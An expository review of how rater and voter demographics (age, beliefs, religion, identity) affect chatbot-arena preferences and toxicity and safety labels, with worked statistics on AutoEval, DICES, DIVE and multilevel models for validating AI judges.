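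advantage = (skill of A − skill of B) + (1/√3) × (adjustment for A − adjustment for B)

Each adjustment is the sum of three numbers, which measure how much more or less the voter's age, ethnic and political groups each like that chatbot than people do on average. The factor 1/√3 keeps the sum on the same scale as a single number. Because the statistical model estimates all the adjustments at once, it can attribute a young Democrat's taste partly to age and partly to politics. The researchers then weighted the groups to match their shares of the population. They describe the weights as census data, but the US census does not ask about party, so the political shares must come from somewhere else.

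Age divided the voters most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people 55 or older, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people. Older voters declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

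Some of this movement must be noise. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models, and nearly tied models tend to change order from one sample to the next. The 1.3 and 1.5 may therefore reflect little real disagreement. Noise alone is less likely to explain why the figure for age is about twice as high, because the groups were of similar size.

It is harder to say why age matters, because participants chose their own topics and the researchers did not control task difficulty. Older people may have asked different questions, on which different models do well, or they may have judged the same kinds of answers differently. If the questions cause the difference, an AI judge that follows younger people's taste could still serve older people well once it sees their questions. If taste causes it, the judge would misjudge older people's preferences even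 on their own questions.

Weighting also corrects only for the traits the researchers measured. HUMAINE did not stratify by sex, education or income, and all its participants had signed up to do paid studies online. HUMAINE covers two countries, and most of its models are from 2025. Its main advantage over Arena is that anyone can download its votes and calculate results for each group.

### France's public arena

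The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, partly because public preference data are mostly in English. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, and that about 89% of its data were in French. French made up 1.5% of one widely used set of conversations from LMSYS.

Termignon and colleagues' French-language arena has the right language for validating a judge for French speakers, but its voters are almost as little known as Arena's. The site requires no account and keeps only a short-term session identifier. Termignon and colleagues chose this to make voting easy and protect privacy, and they accept that it limits what they know about voters. Many voters may be students, since schools and universities use the site widely, about 32% of the prompts concern science, technology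 or education, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills program. Termignon and colleagues warn that the mix of users and their decision to take part affect the ranking, which they call indicative rather than definitive.

Voters there also respond to an answer's formatting and wording. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes in French that picked a winner. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and one with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, those odds would mean win rates of about 52.6% and 53.9%, respectively. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

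They found no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better, so they recommend publishing both. A longer answer with clear headings may be more useful. But a judge that matches these voters may have learned how much formatting they like, and without information about them, nobody can check whether retired readers and students like the same amount.

### Voters became stricter

Even a full published profile of an arena's voters would be out of date as soon as their standards changed. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Any change in the verdicts on such a pair must come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

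For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% across all votes in the study. Fourteen pairs were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase remained when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts and for changes to the website.

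A changing crowd does not fully explain the rise in strictness either. Voters with the same identifier became stricter by 1.90 points a month, although identifiers track network addresses, not necessarily individual people. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI models improved, but they cannot tell higher standards from closer reading or say whether the general public changed in the same way.

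The voters' choices between two answers were steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, though it had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes. Comparisons therefore stay accurate longer than verdicts on whether an answer is good enough. A judge that learned in 2023 which answers were acceptable could disagree with the same voters a year later, while a judge that only picks the better of two answers would probably still agree with them.

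Chen and colleagues also corrected for the change by estimating the monthly rise from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracting it from the verdicts on that model. The average increase for 18 models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An evaluation team can do the same by keeping a few unchanged models in every round of labeling.

### AutoEval and circular validation

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model in place of voters to give newly released models a provisional score. The score can be ready in under an hour, whereas collecting votes takes days. Arena says it trained the reward model on millions of votes.

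AutoEval scores a new model in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from the live site, along with another model's answers to them.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that the new model wins.
4. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes on the other models and computes the ranking as usual.

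Arena labels the result as an AutoEval score and updates it when enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score all models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.

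The reward model could not have memorized votes on models that did not yet exist, so Arena has good evidence that it can predict how its voters will rank new ones. This is useful to a company that wants to know where its next model will rank on Arena. However, the figures are Arena's own, and a correlation across dozens of models of varying quality is easier to achieve than a correct order among the best models, as MT-Bench showed.

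The test cannot show whether people outside the site would agree, because the judge's training votes and validation votes came from the same crowd, and some probably came from the same people. In the older data that Chen and colleagues studied, the 6% of identifiers that were active for at least a month cast 29% of the votes.

If younger people cast 85% of Arena's votes in the example of models X and Y, a perfect reward model would learn that X wins 57.8% of the time. Live votes would confirm this, and the correlation would be as high as possible. In a population where younger people are 30%, Y would still be ahead. The correlation would be just as high whether or not Arena's voters resembled the public, so it can't show whether they do. AutoEval can detect gaps of 10 to 15 points, but in this example a different mix of voters moves the gap by nearly 58 points.

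The overall figure can also hide errors for each group. The reward model has no information about the voter except hints in the prompt. It would give X the same 57.8% chance of winning for older and younger voters, although older voters prefer Y. Its forecasts would be slightly too low for the younger group and much too high for the older group, and these errors would cancel in the total.

The ranked models may also have adapted to the same voters. LMArena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and shares some of the data with them to help them improve their products. If developers train on those votes, the same voters' preferences shape the models, the judge and the reference labels.

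A judge trained on arena votes therefore needs a test on people from outside the arena. Arena's announcement includes one outside benchmark, for image generation, and no breakdown by voter group for any task. HUMAINE's public data would be a reasonable first test for text. Arena could run its reward model on those conversations and compare the model's choices with the votes of people under 35 and over 55. Similar agreement with both groups would be evidence that the judge works beyond the site's own voters, at least in the United States and the United Kingdom. A large gap would give Arena a reason to find out how old its voters are.

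## Which traits of raters change toxicity and offence labels

HUMAINE's voters, who chose between chatbot answers on topics of their own, differed most by age. Raters who label toxic or offensive text judge how harmful a post or comment is, and the traits that divide them are partly different. A developer can usually ask raters only a few questions about themselves, so it helps to know which traits change the labels and by how much.

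### Beliefs about racism and free speech

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured their raters' demographics and beliefs. They recruited 641 Americans on MTurk and sought out Black and conservative workers, because the site's workers are mostly White and lean liberal. Everyone rated the same 15 posts from 1 to 5 for how offensive and how racist they found them. Five posts made anti-Black statements, five contained swearing not aimed at any group, and five were in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans.

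The raters then answered questionnaires on seven attitudes. One questionnaire was the Modern Racism Scale, which measures how far people agree with statements such as "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights." The table shows how some of their traits correlated with their offensiveness ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people with more of the trait tended to find the posts less offensive.

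| Rater's trait | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Modern Racism Scale | −0.51 | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | +0.45 | not significant |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | +0.25 |

Raters' race and gender mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85, and White raters gave them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Women rated the posts as more offensive than men did, by about the same amount.

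Politics looks almost as important as beliefs in the table, but the two overlap heavily. Conservative politics and agreement with the racism scale had a correlation of 0.70. A partial correlation estimates how strongly politics and ratings go together among people with the same score on the scale:

partial correlation = (r_PO − r_PB × r_BO) / √((1 − r_PB²) × (1 − r_BO²))

Here P is politics, B is beliefs and O is the offensiveness rating. With the published figures, this gives (−0.374 + 0.703 × 0.513) / √((1 − 0.703²) × (1 − 0.513²)), or about −0.02. Among raters with the same score on the scale, politics is therefore almost useless for predicting how they will rate the anti-Black posts. By contrast, among raters with the same politics, the correlation between the scale and the ratings weakens only from −0.51 to about −0.38.

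The scale has an advantage, though, because its statements closely resemble the posts. Someone who thinks minorities demand too much will probably not object to a post that makes the same complaint, so the correlation partly reflects the same opinion measured twice. Raters also answered the questionnaires after rating the posts, and some may have adjusted their answers to match their ratings.

Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was closer to ordinary labeling work, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six raters per post. It measured each attitude with only one question. Agreement with racist beliefs still predicted lower offensiveness ratings on anti-Black posts, but weakly (regression coefficient −0.13). Raters' race and gender had no significant effect on any kind of post. The link between beliefs and ratings was likely to weaken anyway, because one question measures a belief less precisely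 than five, and single ratings are noisier than an average over five posts.

### Religion and experience of abuse

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) paid 17,280 Americans on MTurk to rate 20 comments each, drawn from 107,620 comments on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic.

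They estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant and reported it as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.84 raises those odds to 0.46, a probability of about 32%. The table's last column applies each odds ratio to a comparison group that calls 20% of comments toxic, a figure chosen only for illustration.

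| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 20% |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 | 16% |

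Raters who had been targets of abuse were stricter, while those who had only witnessed it were more lenient, perhaps because they had become used to it. Raters answered questions about both experiences after labeling, so the comments may have influenced their answers.

The lack of a difference between conservatives and liberals is compatible with the results of Sap and colleagues. In the earlier table, conservatives found anti-Black posts less offensive and swearing more offensive, and such opposite differences can cancel in a large mixture of comments. Two rater pools with different politics could then call the same share of comments toxic while disagreeing about which ones are. A developer who checks only the overall rate would miss this disagreement, so it is better to compare groups separately for each kind of text.

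Kumar and colleagues also chose comments likely to divide people. They scored candidates with the Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, and took more from the score ranges where pilot raters had disagreed. Raters' traits may matter less on an ordinary feed, where most comments are plainly harmless.

### Raters from the group under attack

If people notice attacks on their own group that others miss, a developer might want raters from each group that the texts mention. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this with three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments, many of which mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

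The overall differences between rater pools were small. LGBTQ raters had about 4% higher odds than the control pool of giving a more toxic rating, and the difference for African American raters was not significant. On whether a comment attacked someone's identity, the odds were about 10% higher for LGBTQ raters and 6% higher for African American raters. The odds ratios were largest for threats, but the pools' threat ratings rarely differed by much because almost no comments contained threats. With 382,500 ratings, even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

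Average ratings can hide disagreement over individual comments. One commenter noted that a killer was Black and his victims were White, then added "Jus' sayin'." None of the control raters called this toxic, but all the African American raters did. The pattern reversed for a sarcastic remark that people would call a White gunman mentally ill instead of a terrorist. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the widest gaps, so they are extreme cases.

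The African American and control pools' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for 12.4% of comments. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the averages were equal. Chance could account for much of the 12.4%, because two sets of five ratings from the same pool would also sometimes differ by a point or more. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of 1, this would happen on about 11% of comments, and if it were 0.8, on about 5%. Chance is a weaker explanation for why the gaps were more common on comments about identity, unless raters find those comments harder to judge.

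Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, studied many more groups. They used an existing dataset of about 136,000 labels that some 8,000 MTurk workers gave to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The dataset includes information about each rater and the target of each post. For 29 traits, they compared raters who shared the target's trait with raters who did not.

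The two sets of raters differed significantly for 16 of the 29 traits. Raters who shared the trait saw more hate for ten of these traits and less for six. Giorgi and colleagues scored how one-sided the disagreements were by subtracting the number where the group saw less hate from the number where it saw more, then dividing by the total number of disagreements. Most scores were between −0.25 and 0.25. A score of 0.25 means the group saw more hate in about 62 of every 100 disagreements. Differences were much larger for transgender, elderly and Mormon raters.

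Sharing the target's identity doesn't reliably predict how a rater will label a post. When the researchers paired every rater trait with every target trait, 900 of 1,950 combinations showed a significant difference, including many in which rater and target had nothing in common. They used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1 after correcting for the number of tests. They also compared one trait at a time, so an apparent effect of age could come partly from religion if older raters were more religious.

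### Race, and the number of raters behind an average

*POPQUORN* is a set of labels from a sample of Americans that matches the country's population in sex, age and race. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 of its raters score the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. With the comment and the rater's gender, age and education held constant, Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters, close to the 0.26-point gap that Sap and colleagues found on anti-Black posts. Hispanic raters scored comments 0.30 points lower than White raters.

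In a separate task, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 workplace emails, and Black raters tended to find the same email more polite than other groups did. Black raters were therefore not harsher on every label. Shifting one group's scores by a fixed amount to correct for this might work for one label and make another worse.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average scores with those from an earlier project for the same Reddit comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters but about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They took this to mean that the earlier raters were probably White.

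The gap in correlations may come from the number of raters in each group. Each comment had 8.7 ratings on average, and in a sample that matches the US population, around six of these would come from White raters and one from a Black rater. Individual raters agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa for many raters, was 0.29), so an average of six ratings is much more reliable than a single rating. If all groups had identical views, a standard formula for the reliability of averages would predict correlations of about 0.64 with six raters and 0.41 with one, almost exactly what Pei and Jurgens reported. The correlations are therefore poor evidence about who the earlier raters were, though the 0.29-point difference in scores does not have this problem.

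The same problem arises when comparing a judge's agreement with two groups, so each group's average or majority label should come from the same number of raters.

### When a significant difference is weak

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had MTurk workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Three workers judged whether each post contained conspiracy claims, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. The researchers used Cramér's V to measure how strongly each label depended on the raters' traits.

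Cramér's V starts from a table that counts, for example, how often members of each party did and did not apply a label. A statistic called chi-square (χ²) measures how far those counts are from what you would expect if party made no difference. It grows with the number of labels, so V divides that out:

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of labels and m is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns in the table. For a yes-or-no label, m − 1 is 1. A V of 0 means no association, and a V of 1 means the trait determines the label completely.

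Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant but weak association between raters' party and the conspiracy label. They reported a Cramér's V of 0.07, and their χ² of 17.28 over about 3,000 labels gives about 0.076. Political ideology was more strongly associated with the hate speech label, with a reported V of 0.17, although the χ² of 111.99 implies about 0.19. The strongest association was between ideology and the speculation label, with a V of 0.27.

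A difference between groups can matter even when V is small, especially for rare labels. Suppose two groups of raters are the same size and V is 0.07. If raters apply a label to half of all posts overall, one group applies it about 46.5% of the time and the other about 53.5%. If they apply it to only a tenth of posts, the rates are about 8% and 12%, so one group flags about 50% more posts than the other. Hate speech was one of the rarer labels in the election posts.

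Republicans and raters further to the right labeled more posts as hate speech than other raters did. The result for anti-Black posts looks like the reverse, but it came from a different task. Here, the instructions counted false statements that damage a person's reputation as hate speech, so raters could apply the label to attacks on politicians. Republicans may have seen more of those attacks as unfair, though the published results do not show which posts they flagged.

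A bigger problem is that the election study had only 34 raters, three of them Republicans. The chi-square test treats the 3,000 labels as independent, but one rater who is quick to see hate speech could supply dozens of similar labels. Three people are too few to separate the effect of party from individual differences, so the study is weak evidence for a party effect of any size. Goyal and colleagues, who had far more labels from each group, provide better evidence that trait effects can be small.

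### Values, knowledge or instructions

Groups of raters may label the same posts differently for several reasons, and a developer needs to know which one applies before deciding how to respond. The groups may have different values, and so understand a post the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable. They may differ in knowledge, for instance if one group misses a slur or misreads a dialect. Or they may interpret the instructions differently and apply the word "toxic" to different things.

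The partial correlations above support the idea that raters' values influence their labels. Knowledge can matter too, because groups differ even on tasks where values have little to do with the answer. In another *POPQUORN* task, 459 people answered questions about short passages, and those with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with only a high school education.

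The evidence that knowledge of dialect explains toxicity labels is weaker than expected. Sap and colleagues predicted that White raters would find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters would, but found no significant difference in either of their studies. They suggest one reason may be that more people outside the Black community now use the dialect on social media. In the second study, conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

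In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "toxic," "hateful" or "offensive." About a tenth of those asked about "toxic" mentioned posts that were off topic or unconstructive, compared with 3% for "offensive" and none for "hateful." The choice of word in the instructions clearly matters, but the pilot does not show that different groups read the same word differently.

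Training may partly explain why LGBTQ raters differed from other raters much more in one study than in another. Kumar and colleagues asked people for their own views and found an odds ratio of 1.64. Goyal and colleagues gave raters definitions, tested them on 50 questions with explanations of the right answers, and found an odds ratio of about 1.04. The studies also used different comments and age groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

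Experiments could separate the three causes more cleanly:

| Cause to test | What to do | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Ask about relevant beliefs in a separate session, then compare raters with similar beliefs | The gap between groups shrinks |
| Knowledge | Give a random half of each group a note explaining the dialect or context | The gap is smaller among those who got the note |
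| Instructions | Give a random half of each group a detailed definition with examples | The gap is smaller among those who got the definition |

In the last test, a strict definition may also shrink the gap by persuading raters to put their own values aside, even if everyone had understood the original wording. Researchers can check this by asking each rater whether the post breaks the rule and whether they personally find it offensive. If the groups agree about the rule but not about their own reactions, values are the likelier cause of the gap.

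To test whether a note closes a gap, a developer has to compare the gap in one half of the sample with the gap in the other. That comparison is twice as uncertain as the overall gap, so measuring the change as precisely as the gap takes about four times as many raters.

The test for values would also work for differences between countries. None of these six studies compares countries, and at least five recruited only in the United States, so they cannot show how much of a country difference would remain among raters with similar moral values. Suppose raters in one country score posts 0.4 points higher than raters in another, but only 0.1 points higher among people who care equally about, say, purity and respect for authority. A quarter of the difference then remains. Even if none did, country would still be worth recording, since recruiting people by country is much easier than recruiting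 them by moral values.

### Which traits to record, in order

Most raters will answer personal questions if they know why researchers are asking. When Pei and Jurgens explained their reasons and let people decline, over 95% of participants filled in the questionnaire. The order of traits below reflects the size of each effect and whether more than one study supports it, and it applies to American raters labeling toxic or offensive text.

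1. Beliefs about the kind of harm in question, such as racism or the limits of free speech. These had the strongest correlations of any trait, up to 0.51 in size for offensiveness ratings, and made political leaning nearly redundant on anti-Black posts. The effects were much weaker with single questions, so use a short scale if there is time.
2. The importance of religion. It had the largest odds ratio for any demographic trait in Kumar and colleagues' sample. In Giorgi and colleagues' data, religious raters also labeled more posts as hate speech and atheists fewer. One question is enough.
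3. Membership of the groups that the texts discuss. The effect ranges from large to negligible between studies, but the disagreements cluster on posts about identity. Record sexual orientation and gender identity as well as race, and keep them separate, because gay raters labeled more hate than others and lesbian raters less.
4. Having been a target of online abuse. The odds ratio of 1.48 is substantial, but it comes from one study. About 29% of that sample said it had happened to them, so even a modest pool will contain enough people to compare.
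5. Political leaning. Its direction depends on the text, and it seems to matter mainly as a stand-in for beliefs. It moves up the list when nobody can ask about beliefs directly or when the texts are about politics.
6. Age. All three studies that tested it found some effect, but they disagree about its direction. Raters aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group in *POPQUORN*, and older raters also saw more hate in Giorgi and colleagues' data. Kumar and colleagues found that people under 35 were the strictest.
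7. Education and parenthood. People with advanced degrees were stricter than high school graduates in Kumar and colleagues' sample, while in Giorgi and colleagues' data people with PhDs saw less hate than others. Parents had 1.33 times the odds of non-parents of calling a comment toxic, but only one study asked.
8. Gender. Women found anti-Black posts more offensive in the first of Sap and colleagues' two studies, but gender had no significant effect in the second, and neither Kumar and colleagues nor Pei and Jurgens found a significant difference between men and women. It is still worth asking, mainly so that others can check whether the pool resembles the public.

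## Whether demographic groups are the right units

Researchers disagree about how much demographic groups matter. Some have shown that people of different ages, races or genders judge the same chatbot reply differently, and they recommend recruiting raters from every group. Others have shown that a rater's demographics barely help predict that rater's labels. Anyone validating an AI judge has to decide whether to compare its agreement with several groups, which takes extra raters and money that are wasted if the groups do not differ.

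### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per item, too few to compare demographic groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has at least 60 ratings for each of 1,340 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered a list of questions about the final reply, such as whether it could cause serious harm. The reply counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of them.

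| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the United States and India | 123, all in the United States |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after quality checks |
| Conversations per rater | A subset | All 350 |
| Traits used in recruiting | Country and gender | Race or ethnicity, age and gender |

One user in DICES-350 suggested looking for "the lynching tree," and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters, so a pool of White raters would probably not have flagged it.

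*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed both parts together, with 101,286 ratings from 252 raters. It used a Bayesian multilevel model, a regression that gives every rater and every conversation a separate baseline. This keeps one strict rater with hundreds of labels from making a whole group look strict. Because the model is Bayesian, it also gives a range of plausible values for each difference, which helps when a group is small.

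The table converts the published estimates for single traits back to the regression's scale, on which the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 1. A positive number means the group was more likely to call a reply unsafe.

| Raters | Compared with | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | White | +1.12 | +0.78 to +1.48 |
| Indigenous | White | +0.82 | +0.21 to +1.44 |
| Latino | White | +0.25 | −0.12 to +0.62 |
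| Black | White | +0.13 | −0.24 to +0.53 |
| East Asian | White | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 |
| Women | Men | +0.22 | −0.02 to +0.46 |

On the same scale, raters with identical recorded traits still varied with a standard deviation of about 0.90. Only the South Asian difference is larger, and it may be a difference between countries, because more than half of the DICES-990 raters lived in India and the regression had no term for country.

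Younger raters flagged more replies than older ones, the clearest effect of any single trait. The pattern did not hold for every conversation. For example, 67% of the oldest group called the lynching reply unsafe, compared with 55% of Gen Z raters.

Homan and colleagues also fitted a model in which the effect of race could vary with gender, age and education. Among East Asian raters, women flagged fewer replies than men, while among White and South Asian raters women flagged more. The separate effect of race mostly faded in this model, so they concluded that race matters mainly in combination with other traits. But the model's coefficients for race describe only male graduates, so they cannot show that race has little effect overall. Homan and colleagues also acknowledge that this model predicted ratings about as well as the simpler one without combinations.

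Some of the most striking combinations come from very few people. The ten Indigenous raters' estimated chance of calling a reply unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' rose by only 11 points.

Expertise also seems to have mattered. In-house safety experts labeled DICES-350, and their labels differed from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations, usually because the experts were stricter.

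### Safety ratings of generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a similar dataset, DIVE, for AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?* They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, covering every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person scored about 50 of the 1,000 image-prompt pairs for harm to themselves and to others. The researchers favored images that trained raters had already disagreed about.

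The average differences were small. A woman's score would be higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for a Gen Z rater compared with someone aged 44 or older. All three moved closer to 0.50 when raters judged harm to others instead of to themselves.

Combining traits can reveal group differences that are weaker when only one trait is considered. Rastogi and colleagues used an index from *GRASP* (2023), which divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12, while Black Gen Z raters scored 1.39 and Black millennials 1.30. These were the only values that stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests, and no combination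 of age and gender stood out.

The researchers then simulated ordinary safety evaluations, which often use about five ratings per item. They drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether the averages fell on opposite sides of the cutoff for "unsafe." They repeated this 100 times and kept only the images where the verdicts differed in the same direction at least half the time. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters, each as a group, flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else passed. White raters passed 17 that everyone else flagged.

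Chance probably explains some of these reversals. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so drawing five of them 100 times mostly reuses the same people. But chance should affect all the groups in much the same way, and White raters showed the opposite pattern from the other three groups, so at least part of the difference is probably real.

### Predicting individual raters

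The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if White raters are stricter on average about some kind of post, a particular White rater may be lenient.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters' demographic groups help to predict their individual labels. They trained three versions of a language model on 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 raters from Kumar and colleagues' data. The baseline had a separate output layer for each rater, which learned from that person's labels. The second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. The third, a control, kept the group layers but shuffled the raters among groups, so the groups no longer matched their demographics.

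The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels.

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

No difference between versions was significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This is weak evidence that groups do not differ, because the baseline had already learned from each rater's own labels, so knowing a group's shared tendency could add little. Kumar and colleagues found clear differences between groups in the same data.

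*Beyond Demographics*, a 2025 follow-up by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, also tested the model on raters who were not in its training data. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, on 147,297 labels by 2,614 raters from five datasets, including DICES-350 and *POPQUORN*. They gave the model the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with a rater ID number, or all of these together.

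For raters whose labels were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made almost no difference. For new raters, demographics barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

Demographics helped with familiar raters mainly when a person's combination of traits was unique in the test data. The combination then worked like an ID number, so the model could learn that person's habits. Combinations that many raters shared gave no consistent gain.

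This is better evidence against using demographics to predict people, but all the raters were American, the model was small, and the datasets shared only four traits, none of them about politics, religion or beliefs. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which demographics predicted labels better than ID numbers did.

Other researchers have also become cautious about relying on demographics. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) concludes that traits such as race and politics influence labels mostly on socially charged tasks, and not consistently on tasks such as judging sentiment. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) predicts raters' labels from their past behavior and omits demographics, citing concerns about using them to predict behavior.

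### How much variation traits explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variance in labels (how spread out they are) raters' recorded traits explained in ten datasets. In some datasets, these traits included attitudes and habits as well as demographics. Their regression gave each text its own baseline to separate differences between raters from differences between texts. Raters' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. Similar traits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

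These percentages understate the importance of raters' traits because the total variance includes differences between texts, which those traits can't explain. For example, a threat is more toxic than a recipe whoever rates it. The last column below divides the traits' share by the variance that remains after removing the texts' share.

| Dataset | Traits' share of all variance | Texts' share | Traits' share of the rest |
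|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 24.3% | 14.0% |
| Toxicity, Sap and colleagues' second study | 4.5% | 56.6% | 10.4% |
| Social bias in online posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 11.4% |
| Offensiveness, *POPQUORN* | 2.9% | 29.0% | 4.1% |
| Politeness, *POPQUORN* | 1.4% | 44.0% | 2.5% |

The traits still explain a modest share of the remaining variation, which mixes lasting differences between people with noise, such as when a rater misreads a comment or would answer differently tomorrow. A regression needs a term for each rater to separate the two.

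### The multilevel model, with an example

A simple multilevel model for labels is

label = item + group + rater + noise

The item term is how harmful or offensive an item seems to people on average. The group term is how much stricter or more lenient a rater's group is than average, and the rater term is how far that person differs from the rest of the group. Noise is whatever remains. If the four terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the labels. Suppose they are as follows:

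| Source | Variance | Share of all variance | Share of variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.50 | 50% | – |
| Group | 0.02 | 2% | 9% |
| Rater | 0.20 | 20% | 91% |
| Noise | 0.28 | 28% | – |

Demographic group accounts for 2% of all the variance (0.02 / 1.00) and 9% of the variance between people (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20)). Both figures are correct, so a paper that reports only one can make the same data look like evidence for or against using demographic groups as units.

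Two groups of equal size would each be √0.02 = 0.14 from the overall average, so they would be 0.28 apart. Raters within a group have a standard deviation of √0.20 = 0.45. If one rater from each group rated the same item, the rater from the stricter group would give the higher rating about 61% of the time, slightly more than the 57% for Black and White raters in DIVE.

### How a small effect can reverse a majority

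Suppose that raters call an item harmful whenever their label is above zero, and that the average item is exactly at zero. Then 58% of the stricter group and 42% of the lenient group would call that item harmful, so the two groups would have opposite majorities.

The groups' majorities differ whenever an item lies within 0.14 of the cutoff. Items have a standard deviation of √0.50 = 0.71, so if they follow a bell curve, a group effect that explains 2% of the variance reverses the majority label on about 16% of them. Among items that 40% to 60% of all raters call harmful, it reverses the label on about four in five.

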